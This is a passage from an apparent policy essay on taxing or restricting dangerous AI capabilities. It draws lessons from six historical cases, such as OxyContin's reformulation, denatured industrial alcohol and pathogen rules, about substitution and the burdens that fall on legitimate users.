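The losses may also have grown over time. Powell and Pacula (2021), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, found that the states most exposed to the reformulation later had larger increases in deaths from fentanyl, a much stronger opioid. They argue that the new tablets enlarged the illegal market, which went on to sell other drugs. Similarly, a tax that sent more customers to sellers of unrestricted AI models could help those sellers improve their products.

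The OxyContin case probably overstates how readily attackers would turn to substitutes. People who were addicted to opioids had a powerful reason to find another drug, whereas some casual attackers would give up.

### Which lessons hold across the six cases

| Case | Main burden on legitimate users | What harmful users could turn to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannabis | Records and legal risk | Illegal sellers | Medical use ended, after a long decline |
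| Hacking tools | Licences and legal uncertainty | Sellers in other countries | HP left a contest, and governments later added exemptions |
| Pathogens | Checks, delays and security costs | Natural sources | More research in total, but less per dollar |
| Industrial alcohol | Additives and permits | Legal liquor, until 1920 | Worked well until Prohibition, then contributed to deaths |
| Soft drinks | Changed recipes | Other sugary products | Almost half the sugar removed |
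| OxyContin | No cheap copies of the old version | Heroin | Heroin deaths offset the painkiller deaths prevented |

In these cases, removal did not work best where the manufacturer could separate the harmful ingredient from the useful ones. Purdue made its tablets harder to abuse without changing how they relieved pain, and the result was disastrous. Denaturing industrial alcohol worked well until 1920, even though the useful ingredient and the harmful one were the same. Most legitimate users of all three altered products lost fairly little. Separability may therefore be a better guide to the dual-use penalty than to whether harm will fall.

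The substitutes people turned to explain the results better. Soft drink buyers mostly accepted sweeteners, while many people who had misused OxyContin turned to heroin. People who might have drunk industrial alcohol could buy legal whisky before 1920, but afterwards they often had only bootleg liquor. The other three cases can't test this explanation because nobody measured how many dangerous people switched to another source. The evidence for it therefore comes from three products, one of them observed under two sets of laws.

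Exemptions do not always fail legitimate users when the paperwork or legal risk is high. Pathogen research grew despite heavy paperwork and criminal penalties, and industrial alcohol grew despite permits and bonds. Cannabis and the early hacking-tool controls are consistent with a link between high burdens and failed exemptions. The soft drinks levy and OxyContin provide no evidence either way, because the levy's exemption for small producers involves little paperwork and OxyContin had no exemption.

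A narrower version holds in the three cases where governments restricted access. The official charge was trivial or zero, and the main burden on legitimate users came from records, delays, security and lawyers. Whether they carried on depended on who bore that burden and how much they gained from the work. Pathogen laboratories had growing federal grants, while a doctor gained almost nothing by registering to prescribe a drug that few patients needed. Under a capability tax, large software companies would be more like the laboratories, and a volunteer who needs the taxed skill a few times a year would be more like the doctor.
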